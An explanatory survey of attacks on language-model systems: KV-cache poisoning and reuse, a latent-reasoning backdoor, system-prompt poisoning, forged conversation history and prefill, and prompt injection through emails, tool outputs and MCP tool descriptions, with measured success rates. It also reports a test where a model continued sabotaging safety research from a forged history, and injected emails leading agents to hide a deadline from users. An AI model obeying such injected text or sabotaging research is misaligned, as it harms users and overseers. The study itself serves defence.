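An attacker who can run programs on the same machine may not need the operator's access. vLLM, a widely used serving program, divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) corrupted that table in a proof of concept using Rowhammer, which accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring ones. A single wrong entry makes one request read another customer's cached values. Depending on whose entry changes, the attacker either sees material from the victim's conversation or feeds material into the victim's answer. In tests on 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers, depending on the model and the judge, recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question. vLLM's maintainers confirmed the flaw and proposed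 a patch.

### Ordinary requests that reach the cache

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, so servers cache the values computed for that text and reuse them. Under prefix reuse, the server does this only when a new request matches an earlier one token for token from the start. The cached values are then the same ones the server would have computed anyway, so an attacker gains nothing by having put them there.

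Some newer software also reuses segments from the middle of a text, whatever came before them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HIJACKKV*, found that this lets an ordinary customer influence other customers' answers. Write KV(c | p) for the keys and values of a segment c when the text p precedes it. The attacker sends a request that consists of a crafted passage p followed by a segment c that other people are likely to use, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The server stores the values for c. A victim later sends a request in which c follows some other text x, and the server recognises the segment and reuses what it stored, although

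$$\mathrm{KV}(c \mid p) \ne \mathrm{KV}(c \mid x)$$

The victim's request contains none of the attacker's text, so filtering that request will not detect the attack. The attacker has the same write access as any other customer but, in the main experiments, far more knowledge of the model. They use an identical copy of it to search for a passage p that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The provider sees only the finished request, as with a search for seeds.

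Zhang and colleagues tested three models of about 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of four collections, with reused segments making up 30% of the victim's context. They report an average success rate of 94% on a single attempt, counting an attempt as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The rate was at least 75% for every combination of model, question set and reuse method, including methods that recompute a tenth of the reused values to keep answers accurate. Recomputing half of the values cut the rate to between 31% and 49% in tests on one model. Crafting also matters, since a plain instruction to give the wrong answer, placed before the segment, worked only 17.5% of the time.

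Without a copy of the target, the attacker has to find the passage on another model and hope it also works on the target. Passages found on Llama 3.1 8B produced the chosen answer about 37% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and much less often on some smaller ones.

All these rates assume that the attacker's version of the segment is in the cache and that the victim's request reuses it. The cache probably already holds clean versions of popular segments, and the server may discard rare ones before anyone needs them. If half of the attacker's attempts to plant a segment succeeded and a tenth of victims' requests then reused it, a 94% success rate would fall to less than 5% per victim's request. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a production service, so the real planting and reuse rates are unknown.

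They conclude that prefix reuse, by contrast, is secure, which holds only if the server can tell whether two prefixes match. Many servers compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from the text, instead of the full text. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, found that several serving programs used hashes for which an attacker can construct a different text with the same hash. After searching for about 30 minutes on two processor cores, they could make vLLM reuse the cached values of a malicious system prompt in place of the real one. The developers of vLLM and two other programs have since fixed the flaws.

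Semantic caches store complete answers and return them for questions of similar meaning. A stronger hash doesn't prevent collisions in these caches, because they are useful only if different questions can match. *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a 2026 paper on such collision attacks, argues that this conflicts directly with collision resistance. Poisoning a semantic cache doesn't change the model's latent state, however, because the cache holds finished text.

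Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, describe an attack that doesn't require a copy of the model. They studied a system that saves the cached values of past answers to help with later questions, but discards the reasoning behind them. The attacker uses the chat interface to elicit misleading reasoning followed by an innocent-looking answer, and then has the answer saved. On three open-weight models, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time when the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. When the victim asked related questions and a retrieval system picked which saved answers to use, it succeeded 16% to 46% of the time.

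To test whether the discarded reasoning mattered, the researchers computed the cache for the same answer with and without it. The version with the reasoning did better for every model and dataset. For the retrieval test, they built the store offline from poisoned entries, and they tested separately whether an attacker could elicit such entries through chat. The 16% to 46% result therefore doesn't account for the difficulty of planting entries and competing with clean ones. They also reran HijackKV on their own tasks, where it succeeded between 2% and 68% of the time. This suggests that the original 94% depends heavily on the setting, but doesn't refute it, because the models and tasks were different.

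### An image that outlasts its removal

Long conversations fill up memory, so some systems drop old images or replace earlier turns with a summary. If they keep the cached values of later tokens, they also keep any information those values contain from the deleted material. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an attacker could exploit this. It uses soft prompts first, to find out whether an attack can persist at all, and then images, which an attacker could actually deliver through a web page or a document.

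Dobre and colleagues built on an earlier attack in which a slightly altered image does nothing noticeable until the user asks a particular question, such as which stock to buy, and the model then gives the attacker's recommendation. When they stopped the model from attending to the image just before that question, the earlier attack never worked. They then optimised new images to work under that condition. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that reads images, the new images succeeded in roughly 80% to 90% of conversations when the target was a stock or a political party, and 40% to 60% when it was a car or a phone.

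Dobre and colleagues located the effect by swapping caches. They generated a conversation with the altered image, then ran the same words through the model again with the clean image. The two resulting caches lined up token for token and differed only because of the alteration. They did the same with a conversation generated from the clean image, then asked the final question with each combination of words and cache. The table counts only cases in which the original attack had worked, so the first row must be 100%.

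| Image behind the conversation's words | Image behind the cache | Success, image optimised for removal at the final question | Success, image optimised for removal after the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | 100% | 100% |
| Altered | Clean | 0% | 0% |
| Clean | Altered | 57% | 92% |
| Clean | Clean | 0% | 0% |

The words alone never triggered the attack, but the altered cache usually did, even with words from a clean conversation. When the researchers used the altered cache for only the first turn, the image optimised for early removal still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 7% for the other image. So the removal time the attacker plans for affects where in the cache the influence ends up.

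The attack also worked after the model had summarised the conversation and could attend only to the system prompt and the summary, whose cached values it kept. It succeeded 89% of the time if the image had been visible until the summary was complete, and 70% if the model could no longer attend to it after the first turn. These rates count the best of three images for each case, chosen by their success in the evaluation itself, which amounts to an attempt budget of three with a perfect way of picking the best image. This selection can make a large difference; in a test with 100-turn conversations, the best-of-three rate was 85% and the average for a single image was 42%.

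Dobre and colleagues needed the model's weights to make the images and didn't test whether the images work on other models. The second row of the table also suggests a remedy, recomputing the cache from the remaining text after deleting an untrusted image. Recomputing takes time and may lose useful information from the old cache.

### Models that communicate or reason without words

In some experimental systems, agents pass each other latent states instead of written messages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, studied one in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge hand over their KV caches. The researchers first used ordinary text attacks to make the system fail, and compared the latent states with those from successful runs. From the differences they extracted a direction u, which they then added to the states z of a clean run with strength α:

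$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha u$$

The system normally solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems. Changing the keys and values in a single handover, with u as the main axis along which the states differed, cut this to between 43% and 50%. Changing one agent's hidden states did less damage, leaving accuracy between 69% and 87%. Random directions of the same strength, applied to the handovers, left it between 72% and 90%, so the damage came mostly from the chosen direction. These results are for the most damaging settings found in a search over layers and strengths. The average setting for handovers left accuracy at 74%.

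This attacker must be able to read and alter the running system's internal states. That rules out an ordinary user, but a company that supplies the cache-transfer component could do it. Tampering with handovers may also be fairly easy to detect. A detector calibrated only on clean runs caught 85% of these attacks at the lowest strength tested and raised false alarms in about 4% of clean runs.

Other models reason in hidden states, feeding each result back in as the next input instead of writing out steps. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, attacked such models with ThoughtSteer, which requires access at training time. The attacker trains the model, optimises the embedding of one unusual token, and publishes the weights. The model then gives a wrong answer when that token appears in a prompt. In models of 124 million to 3 billion parameters, the token flipped at least 99% of otherwise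 correct answers on the problem sets used in training, with little effect on other prompts.

ThoughtSteer belongs to a different threat model from the other attacks here because it changes the model itself, not the latent state of a single run. Once someone has installed the poisoned model, though, ordinary text is enough to trigger it, so the outsider who writes to the office email assistant could do so by including the token in a message. Defenders can't find the attack by reading the model's reasoning, because the model doesn't write out its steps. Parekh found that a simple classifier could separate triggered from normal hidden states almost perfectly, but it needed labelled examples of both, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no examples of triggered states.

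### Whether these results apply to a protected service

Researchers often justify latent attacks as an upper bound on what weaker attackers can achieve. Someone who can edit hidden states has more power than someone who can only type, so a model that stays safe under such edits should also withstand weaker attackers. This argument is reasonable, but the bound is useful only if it is low. If attacks with direct access succeed 94% of the time, the success rate for a user who can only send text could be almost anything.

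Even a low attack success rate (ASR) wouldn't strictly limit what a prompt could achieve, because Xing and colleagues move each hidden state only along the line between two fixed points, and a cleverly worded prompt could produce states elsewhere. When they trained models to resist their attack and then optimised it again, the ASR fell to 12.4%. They didn't test whether those models resisted other attacks or remained useful, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would resist an ordinary jailbreak.

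Public weights make the access realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can edit its hidden states. But the same person can retrain the model to stop refusing, which Xing and colleagues' threat model excludes. A real attacker has no reason to follow that restriction, so the attack is better evidence about how fragile a model's safety training is than about how much extra harm its release would allow.

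The objection that latent attacks provide little evidence about a protected service is therefore right about Latent Fusion Jailbreak and history swapping, because their attackers can do things that no customer can. It is weaker against cache attacks, whose results depend on whether the service shares cached values between requests, reuses segments out of context, or keeps values computed from material it has deleted. A provider that does none of these things faces little risk from HijackKV or from Dobre and colleagues' images.

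Keeping a separate cache for each customer may not be enough. Suppose the email assistant's server reuses text segments, and an outsider emails the company a copy of the company's returns policy with a crafted passage in front. The assistant reads the email, and the server stores the policy's cached values under the company's account. An employee who later asks about the policy could get an answer based on those values, because both requests come from the same customer. This attack is an untested extension of HijackKV, but it follows from how the reuse works. Recomputing the values whenever the preceding text differs would prevent it, but would lose the time that reuse was meant to save.

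## System prompts and conversation history

The system prompt and the conversation history are ordinary text, and anyone who calls a model through its API writes both with every request. Controlling them doesn't require the unusual access that most attacks on the latent state do. They are valuable to an attacker because the text is labeled with a role, and developers train models to give the same words more or less weight depending on who appears to have written them.

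### Roles and their ranking

A program that calls a chat model sends a list of messages, each labelled with a role, usually system, user or assistant (the model itself). The serving software joins them into one sequence of tokens and adds markers to show where each message begins. These markers are tokens like any others, and nothing in the model's arithmetic forces it to obey one role over another. The model learns in training which roles take priority, so it can make mistakes about which one to follow.

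Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, sets out most of the order of priority among inputs. Claude treats a system message as coming from the operator, the business behind the application, and a user message as coming from the end user. A system message overrides a conflicting user message, and a later system message overrides an earlier one. Third-party material belongs in tool results, which rank below both. The rules of the company that trained the model rank highest. Anthropic warns organisations that their instructions cannot disable Claude's built-in safety guidelines, and Claude also resists system messages that seem to work against the user. OpenAI's ranking follows the same order.

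The guide also describes a case in which training disturbed the ranking. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in tool results. As a result, these models can treat a genuine system message as untrusted text and ignore it if it comes right after a tool result.

Suppose someone wants the office email assistant to favour a particular supplier. If an outsider puts that instruction in an email, a model that follows the instruction ranking won't obey it. If an employee types it, the model will probably comply, but only in that employee's conversation. In the system prompt, the same instruction looks like company policy and applies to every employee, and they normally can't see it.

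The system prompt also stays the same from one conversation to the next, so a single hostile edit can affect many conversations. If the inserted instruction works in 5% of conversations and there are 2,000 conversations a day, it succeeds 100 times a day on average. An outsider using email would have to send a new message for nearly every attempt, and someone might notice.

Carelessly written software can give text more authority than its author should have. Anthropic's guide suggests that, on most models, an application can use a system message to relay what the user types while the model is busy. It warns against doing this with tool output or retrieved documents. If the email assistant quoted each new email's subject line in a system message, any outsider could put text in the operator's role by sending an email.

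### When the operator is the attacker

A system prompt can be hostile because the operator wrote it that way, because an honest operator adopted a prompt that someone else had poisoned, or because an insider or intruder edited an honest operator's prompt.

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) describes a hostile operator who builds a phishing application around a malicious prompt and distributes it through an app store. The user sees only a chat window, so protection has to come from the model's training, the model provider's checks and the store.

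The operator and the user can also be the same person, since anyone with an API account can write both the system prompt and the user messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a public contest with roughly this threat model. Contestants could write the system prompt, and they tried to get forbidden help with cyberattacks. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse. By June 5, the public contest had drawn about 100,000 attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

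These rates are low for an attacker who controls the operator's channel, but they measure the whole system, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. A classifier can block a request even if the system prompt has led the model to comply, so the contest provides little evidence of how the model alone would respond to a hostile operator.

### When someone edits the prompt

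Guo and Cai also consider an intruder who changes an honest operator's prompt. The intruder might exploit a flaw in the application or in a library it uses, or intercept traffic between the application and the model. An employee with the right password could change the prompt without doing either. In their threat model, the attacker can rewrite the system prompt freely but cannot alter the model or control most of the users' messages.

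They define poisoning with two prompts, the original s and the poisoned s′. The attack succeeds if there is a non-empty set X of user messages such that

$$M(s', u) \ne M(s, u) \quad \text{for every } u \in X$$

This definition is too broad. An operator who improves a prompt also changes some answers, and random sampling can change an answer without any edit. The formula omits the attacker's goal, which is needed to distinguish poisoning from maintenance.

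The experiments used five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1) and five tasks: judging the emotion in a sentence, spotting spam, finding security flaws in code, answering logic questions and comparing decimal numbers. Guo and Cai tried four strategies. The first told the model to bias its answers. The second put wrong worked examples in the system prompt, and the third reinforced such examples with a few crafted messages at the start of the conversation. The fourth used examples that reached correct conclusions by faulty reasoning.

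Guo and Cai graded each combination as highly, partly or not effective and gave no success rates. The plain instruction worked in every setting. False examples worked better when the attacker could also seed the conversation, but they mainly affected questions that resembled them. Faulty reasoning worked best on the models that don't reason at length before answering. Asking the model to think step by step did not prevent the error, though in the arithmetic task a user could prevent it by spelling out the correct steps.

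It is unsurprising that a plain instruction works, because the system prompt is meant to instruct the model. The tests show how much damage an edit can do once someone has access, but not how often attackers get access. An intruder who can change the prompt may also be able to read the conversations or alter the tools. Editing the prompt is attractive because it changes neither code nor weights, and a hostile sentence can look like ordinary configuration.

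### When an honest operator adopts a poisoned prompt

Many people download system prompts from public collections instead of writing their own. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attacker who uploads a useful-looking prompt, such as one for a history tutor, and waits for someone to adopt it. This qualifies the claim that an outsider cannot write to the email assistant's system prompt. If the firm had copied its prompt from a website, an outsider would have written it before the assistant existed.

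PARASITE aims to give wrong answers to chosen questions while behaving normally on everything else. It searches for a prompt s* that does well on both counts:

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \big[\, L_{\text{target}}(s) + L_{\text{other}}(s) \,\big]$$

The first term is large when the model doesn't give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to a target question, and the second is large when it doesn't answer other questions correctly. The prompt must also read fluently and not resemble the target question. The search needs only black-box access. Another language model first rewrites the whole prompt, and then the search makes small changes to single words, including typos like those in real system prompts. Pham and Le put the cost at about $2 per target.

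In the main test, Pham and Le tried to make the model give any wrong answer to a trivia question it normally got right. The search used ten phrasings of the target question and 20 other questions. They then measured the results on 100 new phrasings and 1,000 new questions. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

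| Model | Target, ordinary prompt | Target, poisoned prompt | Other questions, ordinary prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54 | 33 | 73 | 64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 97 | 33 | 85 | 67 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100 | 28 | 52 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95 | 35 | 57 | 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 52 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 69 | 69 | 61 |

On every model, the attack lowered scores on the target questions far more than on the others. Llama 2 7B scored only 54 on the targets under the ordinary prompt, which seems inconsistent with the rule that the model normally answered these questions correctly. The result is clearest for GPT-4o mini, whose score fell 47 points on the targets and did not fall on the other questions, but Pham and Le tested only ten target questions on each of the two commercial models.

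The abstract reports "minimal degradation" on other questions, but the body of the paper shows a loss of about 20 points on Llama 2 13B and Qwen 2.5 7B, measured against the better of two unpoisoned baselines. An operator might notice a loss that large if they compared several prompts, but would have nothing to compare if they had downloaded only one.

In a second test, the attack had to produce a particular false answer, which is closer to what a propagandist would want. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the poisoned prompt scored 73 for matching that answer when the model chose between two options, compared with 42 for a hand-written prompt. The attack added little when the model answered in its own words, the format people mostly use, where the scores were 62 and 59.

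Reading a poisoned prompt may not reveal the attack. Automated filters, including one that used GPT-5 as a judge, flagged at most about 7% of the poisoned prompts. Pham and Le didn't test whether people would notice anything wrong. Testing the prompt is also unreliable, because the attacker chooses the trigger. If one question in 10,000 touches the target topic, an operator who tests 500 typical questions has a 95% chance of missing it.

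### Forging the model's own words

A model keeps no memory between API calls. Anthropic's reference page *Create a Message* explains that the caller can supply the earlier turns, including the assistant's. OpenAI's API also allows this. A caller can therefore write an assistant turn in which the model appears to have agreed to something it never saw. The model cannot reliably tell this forged history from its own past output.

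Prefill takes this a step further. If the last message in the request has the assistant role, a model that supports prefill continues from that text as the beginning of its own reply. For a reply of n tokens in a context c, the probability splits at any point m:

$$P(y_{1:n} \mid c) = P(y_{1:m} \mid c)\; P(y_{m+1:n} \mid c,\, y_{1:m})$$

Prefill lets the caller write the first m tokens of the reply, so the attack no longer depends on the model producing a compliant opening. Suppose the model opens with a compliant phrase 0.1% of the time and, once it has, continues to a harmful answer 90% of the time. The attack then succeeds in about 0.09% of attempts without prefill and 90% with it. The real gain can be large because safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply. Forged history is weaker because the model still generates the start of its new reply.

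Anthropic's system card calls a complete forged message a full-turn prefill and an unfinished reply a partial-turn prefill, which it describes as more powerful. In an automated audit, two models acting as investigators probed each Claude model in about 2,900 sessions. They could write the tested model's system prompt, user messages, tool results and past replies. Mythos 5 was about as susceptible to full-turn prefill as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and more susceptible than Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview. The audit ran on the model without the safeguards that Fable 5 adds.

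The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports a clearer difference in the same document. It had models act as AI research agents and gave them a history in which they had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never sabotaged research when the history didn't already include sabotage. The institute notes that models may never encounter such a history in deployment, but that a model could also begin to misbehave without anyone forging its history, and a tendency to continue would then matter.

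### Who can still write the model's turns

According to the system card, outside users generally cannot use partial-turn prefill on Claude Opus 4.6 or any later Claude model, and requests that try it return an error. Anthropic confirms this for Fable 5.1 in its migration guide and describes the interface of the current Fable 5.2 as matching Fable 5.1's. The API reference lists one exception. After a refusal, the caller may receive a token that permits a single prefill on a substitute model, but the text must be what the first model had produced before it refused, so the caller cannot write a new opening. Prefill remains available on older Claude models that support it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can use it.

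Removing prefill changes what a test result means. If a partial-turn attack succeeds 40% of the time in a laboratory, that figure estimates what customers could achieve while they can use prefill. After the provider blocks it, the attack still succeeds 40% of the time on the same weights in the laboratory, but customers can't launch it. The figure then measures how fragile the model's training is, which matters for attacks by insiders and by anyone who steals the weights. Many older results need to be reinterpreted this way, including those of the controlled decoding attack, which depends on supplying the start of the reply.

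The audit score for Mythos 5 remains meaningful because it covers complete turns, which API customers can still submit. The card's summary calls the model "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks. A reader who knows that Anthropic has withdrawn prefill might wrongly dismiss this finding as obsolete.

Anthropic has since restricted some changes to history. Its models return their reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back on the next turn. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* says the API now checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are the same as when the model produced it. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. Anthropic introduced it to stop competitors from extracting the hidden reasoning to train their own models, not to stop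 jailbreaks.

A caller can still forge conversation history. If an edited history fails the check, the caller can ask the API to drop the affected thinking blocks, and the request then goes through. The developer version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also explains how to include a turn that another company's model wrote, so the API accepts assistant turns that Claude did not produce. The check protects the link between the reasoning and its context, but it doesn't verify the whole conversation.

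Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that a stored conversation can fail if the operator resumes it with a changed system prompt. An intruder who edited an email assistant's system prompt might therefore cause a burst of errors in conversations already under way, which could help the operator notice the intrusion. New conversations would run normally under the hostile prompt.

Deleting turns, or rewinding, is another form of write access to history. An attacker who meets a refusal can remove the failed attempt from the model's context and try a different wording. Unlike contestants in Anthropic's cyber contests, the company's automated attacker could rewind during attacks of up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of a set of cyber tasks on Fable 5, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. The 5% isn't comparable to the contest results, because it counts tasks while they count submissions,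 and rewinding was only one of several differences between the tests. The check on thinking blocks wouldn't prevent rewinding, since removing the latest turns leaves everything before the earlier blocks unchanged.

Users of a finished product usually have none of these powers. In the email assistant, the firm's software stores the conversation history and labels the roles. An outsider could paste a fake conversation into an email, but the model would receive it as email text.

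### Testing with and without a system prompt

An evaluation with an empty system prompt tests a different system from one that uses a product's prompt. Anthropic's system card reports results for several models both through the API with no system prompt and as in claude.ai, the company's chat product. In the tests below, a Claude model played the user in long conversations. The figures are the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, with the reported margins of error.

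| Topic | Model | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Claude Fable 5 | 58% ± 14 | 96% ± 6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% ± 10 | 85% ± 7 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% ± 9 | 82% ± 8 |
| Child safety | Claude Fable 5 | 88% ± 5 | 96% ± 3 |
| Child safety | Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% ± 3 | 96% ± 2 |
| Child safety | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% ± 3 | 85% ± 4 |

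Fable 5 has the lowest score on self-harm without a system prompt and the highest with one. Adding a system prompt moves Sonnet 4.6 from first to last on both self-harm and child safety, and its child safety score also falls. Some of the margins overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but someone choosing the safest model could reach opposite conclusions from the scores with and without a system prompt.

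The columns may differ in more than the prompt, because Anthropic says classifier settings also vary between products. For self-harm, the prompt is still probably the main cause of Fable 5's improvement. Without a prompt, Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks the extra safeguards, scored 54%, close to Fable 5's 58%. Before release, Anthropic had revised the claude.ai prompt to correct faults its reviewers found in self-harm conversations, so part of the gain may be specific to the situations it tested.

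The effect on single harmful requests was smaller in absolute terms. Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time without a system prompt and 98.5% of the time in claude.ai, which cuts failures by about half. Its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for a distressed person using claude.ai. An API customer bent on misuse can leave the system prompt empty or write a hostile one, and neither column covers hostile prompts. The columns also don't cover the email assistant, which runs under a prompt Anthropic has never seen. Its operator would have to repeat the tests with that prompt, and again after each substantial change to it.

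## Tool outputs and messages between agents

An outsider who can't edit an agent's system prompt or forge its history can still write text that one of its tools will fetch. An office email assistant, for example, has to read strangers' emails to do its job, and those emails reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions.

### From a tool result to a harmful action

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public competition. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls a tool that reads the inbox, and the software adds the result to the model's context. One email is fake marketing from the attacker, containing instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The model treats these instructions as part of its task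 and calls the tool that marks messages as read. The user gets a summary that omits the deadline.

The attack can fail at several points, so its chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{obey})$$

If an agent opens one in five of an outsider's emails, obeys 5% of the injected instructions it reads and always completes the action, then 1% of the emails succeed.

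Studies measure different parts of this product. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) adds the attacker's text to one tool's output in each of 20 scenarios, and counts a success if a chosen string appears in the arguments of a later action by the agent. The success rate covers all 20 scenarios, so it falls if the agent never fetches the text. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success only among runs in which the agent read the injection. When GPT-5.4 read an injection and the attack failed, the agent had ignored the text in 67% of cases and openly refused in 33%. A company that checks its logs only for refusals would therefore miss most of these failed attacks.

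### What an outsider can write

The content that tools return is the easiest part of this channel for an adversary to reach, since anyone can send an email, post a review or comment on public code.

Error messages also go back to the model, so that it can try something else. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) notes that in LlamaIndex, a popular framework for building agents, a call to a tool that doesn't exist returns a "tool not found" result to the model. The framework writes that message, but an error from an outside service can contain whatever the service's owner put there.

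Tool descriptions enter the model's context before it calls any tool, so malicious instructions in a description can affect the agent even if it never uses that tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs called servers. An attacker can publish a server and wait for someone to install it. Checking the server before installation may not help for long, because MCP doesn't tie a description to a fixed version, and *MCPThreatHive* (2026) warns that a server can behave differently after an audit.

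In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested an attacker who controls one installed server. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain API. More than half of the scenarios poisoned the tool description, and others used parameter descriptions or tool responses. Their list of 25 attack classes doesn't list error messages separately. The attack success rate was 22.9% overall, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

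None of the frameworks inspected the descriptions, and in most cases the choice of framework made little difference to the overall attack success rate. One of the exceptions, Pydantic AI, had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios before they reached the model.

Only 255 of the 2,113 successes delivered the planted secret to the researchers' test server, which is 2.8% of all valid runs. That figure probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 other successes the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the attacker's own tools. The tools only recorded these calls. A real attacker would have received them, though not necessarily with a secret in them.

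An outsider normally can't impersonate one agent to another. But if an agent reads text the outsider wrote, that text can influence what the agent passes on to other agents.

### A public competition

In a March 2026 paper, Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The results by model cover 37 scenarios because the researchers dropped four from a trial round.

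Participants could write to one marked gap in an email, file, web page or other outside source. They could see the whole conversation up to that point, the exact action they had to trigger and the tools the agent had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. They could also read the agent's reply and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. The agent had one turn to act and could make as many tool calls as it needed.

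In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a judge model found that the final reply hid it from the user. The reported rates therefore leave out many harmful actions that the user might have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge found it hidden in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%.

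Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, which is doubtful. They reason, correctly, that real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation, but their average includes beginners' attempts and every failure on the way to a working attack. A real attacker could search first and send only the version that works. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time on the same model.

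Attack success rates are higher when counted by scenario than by attempt. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. Opus received about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance and participants had spread their efforts evenly, they would have succeeded at least once in about 80% of scenarios. They did so in only 35%, so Opus's weaknesses seem to be concentrated in particular scenarios, although uneven effort could explain part of the gap.

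The attack success rate was 4.82% in the 18 scenarios where agents called tools such as email or shopping services, 3.13% in the eight where they operated a screen, and 2.51% in the 15 coding scenarios. The screen figure excludes three models that couldn't read images, so the comparison is uneven. The order also differs between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were most vulnerable when operating a screen, at 16.2% and 1.1%, compared with 8.9% and 0.6% when calling tools.

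The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios, built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. The low rate doesn't show that coding agents are safe. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), seven of 30 injection cases (23.3%) succeeded against OpenAI's Codex, and five of 30 (16.7%) succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Code.

Attacks that worked on strong models also tended to work on weak ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to practise on the available model that is hardest to attack.

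### The same text in different places

In their coding tests, Guo and colleagues put the same injected instruction in different files, in the tool description or at the end of the user's prompt while an agent running GPT-5.4 worked through a software project. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) among runs in which the agent read the instruction, for four of their seven harmful goals.

| Where the text appeared | List all files | Add an insecure database query | Copy the account file | Write biased selection code |
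|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool description | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| README file | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% |
| TODO file | 61% | 59% | 0% | 4% |
| Code files | 19% | 11% | 2% | 10% |
| Data files | 30% | 28% | 5% | 5% |

The agent obeyed tool descriptions almost as readily as it obeyed the user, which puts anyone who installs tools written by strangers at risk. For the first two goals, it followed instructions in files meant to guide developers, such as the README, more often than instructions in code or data, but this was not true for biased code. A single attack success rate for "tool outputs" would hide these differences.

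With the same fixed text, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had rates between 0% and 2.6% in each of three kinds of task. But a fixed text is a weak test. In the tool-calling tests, three standard templates all failed against GPT-5.4, while an attack model trained only against the older GPT-4o succeeded in 10 of 30 cases. Guo and colleagues didn't report how often the trained attack succeeded against the newer models.

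In *ASPI*, a test set published in May 2026, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues examined attacks that arrive while an agent is waiting for an answer. They took 728 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and removed one detail from each task so that the agent had to ask for it. They delivered the attack either in ordinary tool output during the complete task or, when the detail was missing, in the answer to the agent's question, along with that detail.

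| Model | Attack in ordinary tool output | Attack in the answer to the agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
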